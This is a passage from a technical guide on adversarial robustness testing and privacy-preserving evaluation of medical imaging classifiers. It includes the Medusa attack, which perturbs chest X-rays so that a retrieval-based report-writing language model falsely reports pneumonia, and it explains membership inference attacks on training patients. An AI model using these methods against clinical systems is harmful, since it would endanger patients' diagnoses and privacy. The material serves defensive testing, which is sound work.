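Bortsova and colleagues also trained target and substitute models on larger sets, from about 39,000 eye photographs to 147,000 tissue images. When both models used the same images and architecture, attacks between pretrained eye classifiers cut the AUC from 0.94 to 0.00, while attacks between classifiers with random starting weights cut it from 0.86 to 0.44. For chest X-rays, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.31 with pretraining and from 0.75 to 0.48 without it. For lymph node images, the drop was smaller with pretraining, from 0.87 to 0.61, than without it, from 0.87 to 0.41.

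Pretraining improved the eye classifier most, the X-ray classifier a little and the lymph node classifier not at all, and its effect on transfer followed the same order. The researchers suggest that networks keep more of their ImageNet features when those features help with the task, which leaves the networks more alike. Starting from the same weights may also make networks alike, whether or not the features help. But pretraining also increased transfer between eye classifiers with different architectures, so shared starting weights can't be the whole explanation. The pattern is plausible, but it comes from only three tasks.

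The substitute's starting weights can decide the test result. Attacks made with a pretrained substitute lowered the pretrained eye classifier's AUC to 0.00, while attacks made with a substitute that had the same architecture but random starting weights lowered it only to 0.80. A tester who skipped pretraining would have called this classifier fairly robust.

Training images matter too. The next table gives the AUC after attacks between networks of the same architecture that both started from random weights.

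| Substitute's training images | Eye | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same images as the target | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Equal number of different images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| About half as many different images | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The different images still came from the same collection, split at random by patient. An outsider whose images come from other hospitals and scanners will probably build a worse substitute than these. Bortsova and colleagues therefore recommend testing several combinations of architecture, starting weights and training data.

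A reasonable first substitute uses the architecture that the vendor most likely chose, starts from ImageNet weights, and is trained on the largest public image collection for the task. Testers can send this model to the hospital to generate attacks on each patient's image without breaching confidentiality, because it contains neither patient data nor the vendor's weights.

### Why universal perturbations transfer less well

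Universal perturbations transferred much less well between medical classifiers. Hirano and colleagues built universal perturbations on Inception V3 and tested them on other architectures. The average fooling rate was about 45% for skin images, 10% for chest X-rays and 2% for retinal scans, the last being close to the rate for random noise. Targeted perturbations did not transfer at all, and their success rates stayed at the level found without an attack.

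Neither differences in training data nor a smaller budget can explain this weak transfer. All the networks started from ImageNet weights and trained on the same medical images, which should have helped the attacker. On chest X-rays, the budget allowed a typical change of 5.45 grey levels per pixel, about twice the maximum that Bortsova and colleagues allowed.

Part of the gap may come from the different measures, because an attack that reorders the scores without pushing them across the decision threshold lowers the AUC but leaves the fooling rate unchanged. The rest probably comes from using one perturbation for every image. A perturbation made for a single image only has to cross the class boundary near that image. Bortsova and colleagues cite evidence that the boundaries of different networks lie closer to each other than to the images, so a perturbation that crosses one boundary is likely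 to cross the other. A universal perturbation has to work for most images at once, and Hirano and colleagues found that the resulting patterns differed between architectures.

Hirano and colleagues offer another explanation, that medical datasets have few classes and are often greyscale. Universal perturbations do transfer better on ImageNet. When Wu and colleagues built perturbations on each of five networks and tested them on the other four, the fooling rates ranged from 30% to 70%. The rates for skin images, which are in colour and have seven classes, fall in this range. But the perturbations on ImageNet and skin images were also larger than those on the retinal scans, so these results can't separate the effects of colour, number of classes and perturbation size.

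In the triage example, an intruder who guesses the architecture wrong may therefore achieve little with a universal perturbation built on a single substitute. The tester should build one perturbation for each plausible architecture and report the strongest result. The tester could also build a single perturbation on several substitutes at once, averaging their losses at each step so that no single network's peculiarities determine the pattern.

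### Public medical models as substitutes

Attackers no longer have to train a medical substitute themselves, because research groups have published foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of medical data for others to adapt. Many are image-text encoders, which turn an X-ray and a written report each into a list of numbers called an embedding. The two embeddings point in similar directions if the report fits the image.

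Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Medusa*, used such encoders to attack a system that writes reports. The target system turns an X-ray into an embedding, finds the five closest reports in a library, and gives them to a language model that writes a new report. The attacker perturbs a normal X-ray so that its embedding moves towards reports of pneumonia and away from the correct one. The loss is

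L = −log( W / (W + R) )

Here s is the cosine similarity between the X-ray's embedding and a report's embedding, W is the sum of exp(s/0.07) over the wrong reports, and R is exp(s/0.07) for the correct report. If the correct report has a similarity of 0.3 and the only wrong report has a similarity of 0.2, the loss is 1.64. If the perturbation swaps the two similarities, the loss drops to 0.21.

The attacker doesn't know which encoder the target uses, so the method averages the loss over several public medical encoders and one general encoder, CLIP. A penalty discourages perturbations that affect the encoders in different ways. The method also sets some of the encoders aside and uses them to refine the perturbation, so that it doesn't fit only the other encoders.

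Shang and colleagues tested it on 100 normal chest X-rays. The next table shows how often the target system reported pneumonia when it used LLaVA-Med as its language model with each of three encoders.

| Largest pixel change | PMC-CLIP | MONET | BiomedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 grey levels | 98% | 14% | 48% |
| 8 grey levels | 98% | 63% | 66% |
| 32 grey levels | 99% | 87% | 93% |

The average success rate exceeds 90%, as the abstract claims, only in the last row. In the other three combinations of language model and diagnosis, the average over the three encoders was between 82% and 84% even at 32 grey levels. Bortsova and colleagues could see changes of about 2.5 levels on X-rays, so a radiologist would probably notice a perturbation of 32. The 2-level results are more worrying, and they depend heavily on the encoder. Older methods that also combined several substitutes did about as well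 as Medusa against PMC-CLIP, but in the test with 8 grey levels they succeeded only 2% of the time against MONET.

These attacks computed a new perturbation for each X-ray and targeted a report-writing system, so the percentages don't apply to a classifier with a fixed list of diagnoses. But if a developer built the classifier on a public encoder, a tester who identifies that encoder has most of the weights and can attack its embeddings directly, as Wang, Yang and colleagues did in pathology. Their perturbation also transferred to other networks, so an attack may work even if the tester picks the wrong encoder.

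### Robust models make stronger substitutes

The training method also affects how useful a substitute is. Adversarial training teaches a network to classify perturbed images correctly. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found that perturbations built on adversarially trained networks transfer better to other networks. They built perturbations of up to 16 grey levels on eight substitutes, four with standard training and four with adversarial training, and tested them on 16 larger networks using 2,000 ImageNet photographs.

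| Substitute's training | Accuracy of standard targets | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarial | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Attacks built on an adversarially trained substitute reduced the target's accuracy more than attacks built on an ordinary one. The difference was only about 6 percentage points for ordinary targets but 35 for adversarially trained targets. A tester who used only ordinary substitutes would overestimate how well an adversarially trained product resists transferred attacks. If the vendor says it used adversarial training, at least one substitute should be adversarially trained too.

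Awad and colleagues think adversarial training makes networks rely on meaningful parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, instead of the local textures they rely on after standard training. Different networks are more likely to share the meaningful features, so a perturbation that disrupts those features should transfer better. Their evidence is a visual comparison of which pixels influenced the networks, so the explanation is less certain than the accuracy figures.

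They did not test medical images, and their budget was about six times that of Bortsova and colleagues. Their attack, momentum integrated gradients, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's distance from black, so it never changes completely black pixels, a limitation on dark scans. PGD can change those pixels, so it would be the safer choice for retinal scans.

### Training the substitute on the target's answers

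Queries can also improve a substitute. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, train one to imitate the target around a single image. They start with about 300 images similar to the one under attack, label them with the target's answers and train the substitute on them. Then they repeat the following steps:

1. Attack the substitute using its weights.
2. Submit the perturbed image to the target.
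3. If the target's label changes, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the failed image and the target's answer to the training set, narrow the range of perturbations to search, and train the substitute again.

Each failure corrects the substitute where it differed from the target. The procedure also needs far fewer than two million queries initially, but they produce a perturbation for only one image. That would suit the clinic that uploads its own borderline X-rays to an insurer's classifier, because the clinic already has similar images. Testing on hundreds of patients would require repeating the procedure for every image.

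Chistyakova and Pautov prove that the method finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds. The proof assumes that the substitute learns the target's answers with enough confidence and that the attack on the substitute succeeds in each round. If the target gave the same label to every image within the budget, no adversarial example would exist and the guarantee could not apply. They ran their experiments on ordinary photographs, so a hospital would first have to check whether a few hundred scans are enough to train a substitute that imitates a medical classifier.

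## Measuring the effect on patient images that stay in the hospital

After building a perturbation by any method, a tester still has to measure its effect on real clinical images. Data-protection law makes it hard to take those images out of the hospital, so the test usually has to be run there.

### What the law restricts

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of health data unless an exception applies. The exceptions include the patient's explicit consent, medical care, and scientific research with legal safeguards. "Processing" covers storage and analysis as well as sharing, so a hospital needs a legal basis even for a test on its own computers. The regulation does not cover anonymous data, but data are anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the patient. A hospital that replaces names with codes and keeps the key still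 holds personal data.

In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the health privacy law HIPAA limits what patient information hospitals and insurers may disclose, but it exempts de-identified data. A hospital can de-identify data by removing 18 types of identifier, such as names, record numbers and all dates except the year, provided it doesn't know that the remaining information could identify the patient. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine that the risk of re-identification is very small.

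Both laws also allow some sharing of identifiable data under contract, so "cannot be shared" often means nobody has completed the paperwork. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, note that data transfer agreements often take several months or more. A hospital also has little reason to hurry, since it may carry more of the risk than the developer and receive less of the benefit.

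De-identification works less well for images than for tables. Software can delete the patient's name from a DICOM header, but some machines also print it into the picture, and a head scan contains enough of the surface to reconstruct a face. The anatomy also remains after de-identification. Finlayson and colleagues compared X-rays and retinal images to fingerprints, and someone with a second, named image of the same patient might be able to match the two. According to a study in *npj Digital Medicine*, reported in The Week's *Can AI identify you from medical images?* (2026), foundation models for medical imaging could enable re-identification.

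The European Health Data Space will give testers a standard route to hospitals' patient images. Regulation (EU) 2025/327 came into force on 26 March 2025, and most of its rules on reusing health data apply from 26 March 2029. It permits reuse for purposes that include testing and evaluating algorithms, including those in medical devices. Testers with a permit will work in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which they may download only non-personal data, such as anonymised statistics. They will have to bring the classifier and the perturbation into that environment and take only counts out. Until 2029, testers can make the same arrangement with individual hospitals.

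### The on-site procedure

The tester prepares the whole test and the hospital runs it:

1. The tester chooses the perturbation, the budget and the measures, and records a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short code that changes if the file changes, so nobody can quietly adjust the perturbation after seeing results.
2. The tester packs the classifier, the perturbation, a random control of the same norm and a script into a container, which is a software package that includes everything it needs to run. A rehearsal on public images catches most faults.
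3. Hospital staff inspect the container and run it without a network connection.
4. Staff select the images by a rule agreed in advance, such as every adult chest X-ray taken in March.
5. The script classifies each image three times: unchanged, with the perturbation, and with the random control. Each version goes through the processing steps used in the clinic.
6. The script counts the answers and deletes the results for individual images.
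7. Staff check the counts and release them.

For a two-class model, four counts describe the effect of the perturbation. Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 chest X-rays and obtains these:

| Answer on the unchanged image | "Pneumonia" after perturbation | "No pneumonia" after perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia" (220) | 70 | 150 |
| "No pneumonia" (780) | 0 | 780 |

The fooling rate is 150 out of 1,000, or 15%, and the classifier has lost 68% of its pneumonia findings. Neither figure requires diagnosis labels. A second table of the same form gives the effect of the random control.

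The counts don't show how many of the 150 patients really had pneumonia. To find out how the attack affects sensitivity (the share of sick patients whom the classifier identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom it clears), the hospital needs a reliable diagnosis for every image:

| Expert diagnosis | X-rays | Called "pneumonia", unchanged | Called "pneumonia", perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
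| Pneumonia | 200 | 180 | 60 |
| No pneumonia | 800 | 40 | 10 |

Sensitivity falls from 90% to 30%, while specificity rises from 95% to almost 99%, because the attack removes false alarms along with true findings. A hospital that looked only at specificity would think the classifier had improved.

A hospital can save most of the labelling time by having radiologists read only the images for which the attack changed the classifier's answer. In this example, they would read 150 X-rays instead of 1,000 and find that the attack hid 120 cases of pneumonia. They could not calculate the sensitivity, which requires the total number of sick patients. The radiologists should read the X-rays as they were before the attack altered them, without seeing the classifier's answers.

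### Sending attack code instead of a finished perturbation

A finished perturbation tests only one attack, which the tester prepared without seeing the hospital's images. Sending code that searches for perturbations on those images gives a stronger test, because PGD can fit a separate perturbation to each scan. The code can also build a universal perturbation from the hospital's scans, which usually produce a stronger one than photographs do. It then has to measure the effect on patients whose scans it didn't use to build the perturbation.

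The stronger test needs more computing power. The PGD set-up Durgule describes, with 20 steps and three restarts, computes 60 gradients per image. If a gradient takes three times as long as a classification, the 60 gradients take as long as 180 classifications, while testing a finished perturbation and its control takes three.

| | Finished perturbation | PGD on each image |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images at 200 classifications a second | 15 seconds | 15 minutes |
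| 1,000 images at 2 classifications a second | 25 minutes | 25 hours |
| What the classifier must provide | Answers | Gradients |
| Attacker it represents | Device that adds one fixed array | Clinic that alters its own images |

The first speed is realistic for a graphics processor and the second for an old office PC. Getting gradients can be a bigger obstacle than speed, since vendors often deliver software that only returns predictions. A vendor who wants a PGD test has to supply a version that also computes gradients.

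Attack code can also fail without anyone noticing. If a software fault makes the gradients zero, PGD changes nothing and the classifier looks robust. The tester can't inspect individual images, so the code should return the average loss before and after the attack. The rehearsal should include a classifier known to be vulnerable, and the attack must succeed on it.

It makes sense for the hospital to test the finished perturbation first. If it makes the classifier miss half of the pneumonia cases, the hospital already knows that the classifier is vulnerable. If it has little effect, the hospital should run the attack code before concluding anything about robustness.

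### What a classifier reveals about its training patients

On-site evaluation protects the patients whose images the hospital uses for the test, but not the patients whose images the developer used to train the classifier, because every copy of the classifier contains traces of their images.

A membership inference attack tries to find out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. The attacker submits an image of that person and looks at the classifier's confidence, which is often slightly higher for training images than for new ones. Earlier studies mostly measured how well such attacks work on average. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, published in *Nature* in June, measured the risk for each patient. They used seven datasets: two of chest X-rays, one each of skin images, retinal images and mammograms, and two without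 images (electrocardiograms and emergency department records). For each dataset, they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients.
2. For each image or record, they collected the models' confidence p in the correct answer, and separated the models that had trained on it from those that had not.
3. They converted each confidence to ln(p / (1 − p)), which makes the values roughly follow a bell curve.
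4. From the mean μ and variance σ² of each group, they calculated

AUC = Φ( (μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, "in" refers to the models trained on the record, and "out" refers to the others. The AUC in this case is the probability that an "in" model is more confident than an "out" model, and 0.5 again means guessing.

Suppose models are typically 95% confident on one X-ray if they were trained on it and 80% confident if they weren't. In log-odds, these values are 2.94 and 1.39. If the log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups of models, the AUC is about 0.99. For an X-ray with confidences of 90% and 89%, it would be only 0.56. Each patient's score is the highest among their records, because recognising one record is enough to show that the patient was in the training set.

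In aggregate, the attacks did little better than guessing, yet every dataset contained a few patients for whom they were almost always right. Larger models exposed more people. On the skin images, these were the shares of patients with an AUC of at least 0.95:

| Model | Highly exposed patients |
|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (WRN-28-2) | None |
| Larger convolutional network (WRN-40-4) | 1 in 10,000 |
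| Vision transformer, 64 × 64 pixel images | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vision transformer, 128 × 128 pixel images | 1 in 10 |

The last of these models was pretrained on more than 14 million everyday images, so it resembles the fine-tuned classifiers that hospitals are likely to use. The 1 in 10 figure is the most alarming in the study but also one of the less certain, because the skin dataset doesn't identify patients and the researchers counted every image as a different person. They also reused the small model's training settings. On the much larger CheXpert collection of chest X-rays, exposure also rose with model size, but the attacks were generally less successful.

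Patients from small groups were often the most exposed. Knolle and colleagues compared the most vulnerable 1% of records with each whole dataset:

| Dataset | Group | Frequency among the most vulnerable records, compared with the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Findings suspicious of cancer | +1,179% |
| Mammograms | Extremely dense breasts | +755% |
| Mammograms | Almost entirely fatty breasts | +90% |
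| Emergency records | Medicaid insurance | +126% |
| Emergency records | Black patients | +31% |
| Emergency records | Cancer diagnosis | +18% |

Suspicious mammograms were almost 13 times as common among the most vulnerable records as in the dataset as a whole, even though the models were trained only to predict breast density, without the tumour findings. A model may have to memorise unusual images to classify them well. Group size had a weak to moderate correlation with exposure, so it explains only part of the pattern.

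An attack of this kind can require few resources. Knolle and colleagues attacked two chest X-ray models from TorchXRayVision, a public software library, without access to the training data or a graphics processor. They compared each model's confidence with that of a third model from the same library and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The training images came from one hospital and the comparison images from another, so the attack may partly have identified the hospital instead of the patient.

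The attacker must already have the patient's image, or at least part of the record, which limits the harm. Learning that someone's X-ray was in the training data reveals little if the data came from a general collection, but it reveals the diagnosis if the developer trained the model only on patients with a certain cancer.

Federated learning, in which hospitals train a model together without pooling their data, doesn't prevent these attacks, because they target the finished model. Differential privacy helps by adding random noise to the weight updates during training, so no single record can change the model much. The strength of this protection is also written as ε, but it is unrelated to the perturbation budget, and smaller values protect more. In the experiments, stronger protection lowered the risk, but even at ε = 1 some patients remained more exposed than the guarantee for a single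 record would allow, because they had contributed several records. Developers would have to apply the guarantee to all of a patient's records together. Physics World (2026) reports that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted such tools.

Publishing a classifier's weights so that outsiders can test it therefore puts patients' privacy at risk and helps attackers compute perturbations. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, concluded in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. The *Nature* researchers, several of whom work at the Technical University of Munich, want developers to assess the risk to individual patients before release and to control access strictly (TUM, 2026). A tester who receives weights should store them as carefully as patient records and delete them after the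 test.

### What may leave the site

Counts are much safer to release than images, but a small count can still identify a patient. If a table shows one patient over 90 with a rare tumour for whom the model's answer changed, a colleague may know who it is. Hospitals often withhold small counts for this reason, and the US agency that runs Medicare does not allow the release of counts from 1 to 10. Hiding one count is not enough if a reader can work it out from the total and the other counts.

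Detailed tables soon run into such limits. A seven-class skin classifier has 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 combinations of diagnosis, original answer and perturbed answer. The 3,015 test images that Hirano and colleagues used would average fewer than nine per combination. The hospital should then report only totals for each diagnosis or each target class.

Suppressing small counts loses the tester little information when a small count is a good result. If the random control changed "fewer than 11" of 1,000 answers, its fooling rate is at most 1%. Repeated tests need more care. If a hospital reports results for 500 patients and later for the same 500 plus one, anyone can subtract the first table from the second and learn the classifier's answer for the added patient.

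Confidence scores for individual images should stay on site because membership inference relies on them. The smallest perturbation that changes each image's answer would be a useful measure of robustness, but it should stay on site too. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) describes how to use an image's distance from the class boundary to infer whether the image was in the training data. A hospital can instead report how many answers changed at each of several perturbation budgets.

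A perturbed scan is still a scan of the patient, so it must also stay in the hospital. The perturbation alone looks like noise, but PGD computes it from gradients at the patient's image, and someone with the model's weights could search for images that would produce the same pattern. Knolle and colleagues point to a related danger in federated learning, where weight updates also come from gradients on patient data and access to them allows stronger privacy attacks. A universal perturbation combines steps from many images, which should make any one patient harder to recover. This is plausible but unmeasured, so the hospital should delete perturbations fitted to its patients once it has the counts.

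### Platforms that bring the model to the data

Hospitals can use MedPerf instead of building their own tools for on-site evaluation. MedPerf is an open platform for federated evaluation, in which several hospitals run the same model on their own data and share only the results. MLCommons, an association of companies and universities that maintains AI benchmarks, launched it in 2023. MLCommons says the platform's principle is that medical data never leaves the provider's premises.

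A MedPerf benchmark has three containers. The first prepares the images, the second runs the model and returns predictions, and the third compares the predictions with the labels and writes a results file. The hospital reviews this file and decides whether to upload it. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), which reviews such platforms while presenting a competing design, says this local workflow supports disclosure control, security and auditing.

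The largest use that Karargyris and colleagues describe was the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, in which 32 sites on six continents ran 41 models that outline brain tumours on scans. Smaller pilots covered brain tumours, the pancreas and the phases of surgery, and some used public data to simulate separate hospitals. Users complained about thin documentation and minimal error logs, which would especially hinder anyone debugging attack code remotely.

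None of these uses was an adversarial test, but a tester could run one with the existing design by registering three versions of the classifier: the original, one that adds the perturbation to each image, and one that adds the random control. Comparing each version's predictions with the labels would give sensitivity and specificity. For the fooling rate, the third container would have to compare predictions with the original classifier's answers instead of the labels. PGD is harder to fit in because the model container's only function returns predictions, so the attack would have to run inside that container.

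The vendor may not want the hospital to see the weights. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can protect both the weights and the patient images. It is a part of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory and proves which program it is running. According to *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026), MedPerf has been available in such enclaves on Google's cloud since August 2026, and neither the participants nor Google can view the patient data or the model code. The machines have powerful graphics processors, so they could also run PGD. But the images still go to Google's computers, and a hospital whose rules forbid sending them there would need its own enclave. MLCommons has built a prototype that can run on the hospital's premises or in the cloud.

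These platforms protect the test images, but Karargyris and colleagues leave the privacy of the training data to the model's owner. A hospital that receives a classifier through MedPerf could therefore in principle use it for membership inference on another hospital's patients.

A result from one hospital may not hold at another. Mitchell reports that one model in the brain tumour work reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another. If ordinary accuracy can vary that much, a fooling rate probably can too, so a vendor who sells to many hospitals should test at several.

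### Public and generated images

A tester who can't find a willing hospital may use a public dataset. CheXpert contains 224,313 chest X-rays from 64,539 patients at Stanford Hospital, and MIMIC-CXR contains 377,110 from 65,379 patients at a Boston hospital. Both datasets are free, anyone can repeat the test, and the tester can run the attack code on a fast machine with full error logs.

But the vendor may have trained the classifier on the same images. A classifier tends to be more confident about images it has trained on, so a perturbation may have to be larger to change its answer, and the test would make the classifier look more robust than it is. The tester should ask the vendor for a list of training collections and use one that isn't on it. A collection published after the vendor finished training is even safer.

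Public images also come from other scanners and patients, and the files may have been processed differently. For instance, a widely used version of MIMIC-CXR is in JPEG format, which discards some fine detail, while a hospital's PACS supplies DICOM files. Software extracted the labels in both collections from radiologists' reports, so they need checking too. Knolle and colleagues measured the accuracy of their chest X-ray models on a separate set of 668 images with diagnoses verified by experts.

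Generated images avoid the overlap with the vendor's training set, unless the vendor trained on the same generator's output. Their realism is harder to judge. Radiologists mistook many of the generated X-rays in the study by Tordjman and colleagues for real ones, but a perturbation works on fine textures that a doctor may not notice. If the generator makes bones too smooth, the classifier may be easier or harder to fool than it would be on a real scan.

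A hospital can check whether generated X-rays are a suitable substitute for its own by applying the same perturbation to both and comparing the fooling rates. If the rates agree for several perturbations, the generated set can be used for later tests of similar classifiers. The hospital still has to test on real images at least once, but generated images can reduce the number of on-site tests.

Generators can also leak the data they were meant to protect. *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2025) reports that a common type of image generator can store patients' scans and reproduce them. A hospital that trains a generator on its own scans should therefore compare the output with the training images and remove near copies before sending anything to a tester.

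## Reading the numbers: controls, sample size and misleading results

The tester has to interpret the few counts that the hospital sends back. The fooling rate depends heavily on how many of the patients are ill.

### One fooling rate, two opposite outcomes

In a chest X-ray test where half the images showed pneumonia, Hirano and colleagues measured a fooling rate of about 50% on both VGG16 and VGG19, although the perturbations pushed the two networks towards opposite answers.

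Few clinics see pneumonia in half of their patients. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have it, and the classifier labels every image correctly without an attack. A perturbation that makes it label every image "no pneumonia" changes only 50 predictions, so the fooling rate is 5%, but the sensitivity is zero. Random noise alone changed 7.2% of ResNet50's predictions in the X-ray tests, so a tester who looked only at the fooling rate could mistake this attack for noise.

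The fooling rate combines two separate rates. If π is the share of patients with the disease, f₁ the share of their answers that change, and f₀ the share of healthy patients' answers that change, then

fooling rate = π · f₁ + (1 − π) · f₀

| Effect of the perturbation | f₁ | f₀ | Fooling rate, half of patients ill | Fooling rate, 5% ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every image becomes "no pneumonia" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 5% |
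| Every image becomes "pneumonia" | 0% | 100% | 50% | 95% |
| Four in five answers swap | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The tester should report results for each class separately and calculate any overall figure using the clinic's own disease prevalence. If the classifier already makes mistakes, f₁ also counts missed cases that the perturbation corrects, so it is clearer to report sensitivity and specificity with and without the attack. Without diagnosis labels, the tester can group images by the classifier's original prediction.

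Classifiers with more classes have the same problem. Without an attack, the model classifies about 65% of the skin images as moles. An attack that made it classify every image as a mole would change about 35% of its answers and hide every melanoma, while one that made it classify every image as melanoma would change about 90%. Maximising the fooling rate favours the second attack, so an untargeted test may never reveal the first, which is more dangerous.

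### Three controls

The usual control is random noise, which needs to match the attack in size. Under an L∞ limit of ε, FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full ε. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has a root-mean-square change of ε/√3, only 58% as large. Using this weaker noise as the control would overstate how much more damage the attack does than random noise of the same size.

Bortsova and colleagues avoided the mismatch by shuffling the perturbation's pixels at random. The shuffled copy contains exactly the same changes in different places, so both norms stay the same. These are the AUCs for perturbations built on a substitute model with ε = 0.06, the largest budget they tried:

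| Images and attack | No attack | Perturbation | Shuffled copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye, FGSM | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Eye, PGD | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Chest X-ray, FGSM | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Lymph node, FGSM | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

On eye images, the shuffled FGSM perturbation caused about a quarter of the drop that the original did, so part of that attack's effect was ordinary image damage. At ε = 0.02, the shuffled copy lowered the AUC by only 0.01.

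Shuffling a smooth universal perturbation turns its bands into fine noise, which resizing mostly removes. A mirror image is a useful extra control because it keeps the texture. If the mirrored copy works almost as well as the original, the classifier is probably sensitive to the texture itself, as networks were to Perlin noise.

For a targeted attack, the tester also needs the baseline without an attack. If s is the targeted success rate and b is the baseline, then roughly

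share of available images moved = (s − b) / (1 − b)

Minagi and colleagues used a photograph-based perturbation to push Inception V3 towards answering "pneumonia". The success rate was 60.0%, compared with 45.0% under random noise. Relative to the noise baseline, the attack added only 15 of a possible 55 percentage points, or 27%. This calculation assumes that no image leaves the target class. A script that records the model's answer for each image before and after the attack can count the changes directly.

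### How precise the rate is

A test on another group of patients would give a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this variation is likely to be. If the tester repeated the test on many groups and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a rate p measured on N independent images, the simplest version is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / N )

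The 81.7% fooling rate on 540 X-rays has a 95% confidence interval of ±3.3 percentage points, or about 78% to 85%. Testing four times as many images would halve the width of the interval.

Sensitivity is less precise because it depends only on the patients who are ill. If a test on 1,000 patients includes 50 with pneumonia and the attack hides 25 of these cases, the loss is 50% ± 14 points. Narrowing that to ± 5 points would take about 384 pneumonia cases, or nearly 7,700 patients at 5% prevalence. It is easier to select extra pneumonia images, report each class separately and use the formula above to calculate the clinic's fooling rate.

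The simple interval fails when no answers change, because it gives 0% ± 0. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no changes in N images would be (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/N, known as the rule of three. Zero changes in 300 images are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, or 500 patients a year in a hospital that takes 50,000 X-rays. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the same rule for drug trials in which nobody reported a side effect, and adds that the reader must ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects.

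Other interval formulas work better near 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval for zero changes in 300 images runs from 0% to 1.3%. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of interval on 24 medical imaging tasks. The number of cases needed for a reliable interval ranged from a few dozen to several thousand. Averages that gave each class equal weight needed more cases than results pooled over all images, so a test that reports rare classes fairly has to be larger.

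A small difference between the perturbation and its control may also be due to chance. Suppose 12 answers change under only one of the two, nine under the perturbation and three under the control. If the two were equally effective, the perturbation would account for nine or more of the 12 about 7% of the time, as often as 12 coin tosses give nine or more heads.

All these intervals describe one perturbation file and don't cover the variation between perturbations built from the same photographs in a different order. A tester who tries ten files and reports the strongest will slightly overstate its effect, because its result on those patients was probably partly luck. Measuring it again on new patients removes this bias.

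### Several images from one patient

The formulas assume that each image is independent. Retinal OCT images often aren't, because a scanner records a stack of thin slices and neighbouring slices look almost the same. If a perturbation changes the model's answer on one slice, it will probably change it on the next. The public OCT collection used by Hirano and colleagues contains about 109,000 images from 5,319 patients, or about 20 per patient.

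The intra-cluster correlation ρ measures how alike the results from one patient are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives the usual correction, called the design effect. With m images per patient, the variance of the result grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the 300 images with no changed answers came from 30 patients, ten from each, with ρ = 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 300 images carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 5.5% on the true rate, instead of 1%. If all ten images from each patient always gave the same result, the 300 images would carry only as much information as 30 independent ones, and the limit would be 10%.

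The simplest remedy is to use one image per patient. Another is the cluster bootstrap, which *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* proposes for radiology data. The script randomly draws as many patients as the original test had, with replacement, keeps all the images of each patient drawn, and recalculates the rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If no answers changed, every repetition gives zero and the bootstrap wrongly suggests certainty, so the tester should use the rule of three with the number of patients.

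The bootstrap requires a record of which images belong to the same patient, so the hospital has to run it before deleting the individual results. Researchers do not always keep this record. *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer* reports image-level Wilson intervals and acknowledges that several images could have come from one patient, because the dataset did not link images to patients.

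Images from one patient can also end up in both the training and test sets. Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage*, found that this raised measured accuracy by 5 to 30 percentage points on OCT images. In an earlier version of the same retinal collection, 92% of the test images came from patients who also had images in the training set.

Hirano and colleagues selected their OCT images at random within each class and don't mention splitting them by patient. Some of the medical images used to build perturbations may therefore have been near copies of the test images, giving those perturbations an advantage over ones built from photographs. Nobody has measured how much this contributed to the gap between the two attacks. A new test should split the images by patient before any perturbations are built.

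### Whether a doctor would see it

A high fooling rate matters less if the perturbation is obvious to the person reading the scan. Researchers often estimate visibility with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images in small windows and equals 1 when they are identical. If the average brightness of a window stays the same, the index reduces to

SSIM = (2σ_xy + C) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C)

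where σ_x² and σ_y² are the variances of the original and perturbed pixels, σ_xy is their covariance, and C is a constant, usually 58.5 for images with 256 grey levels.

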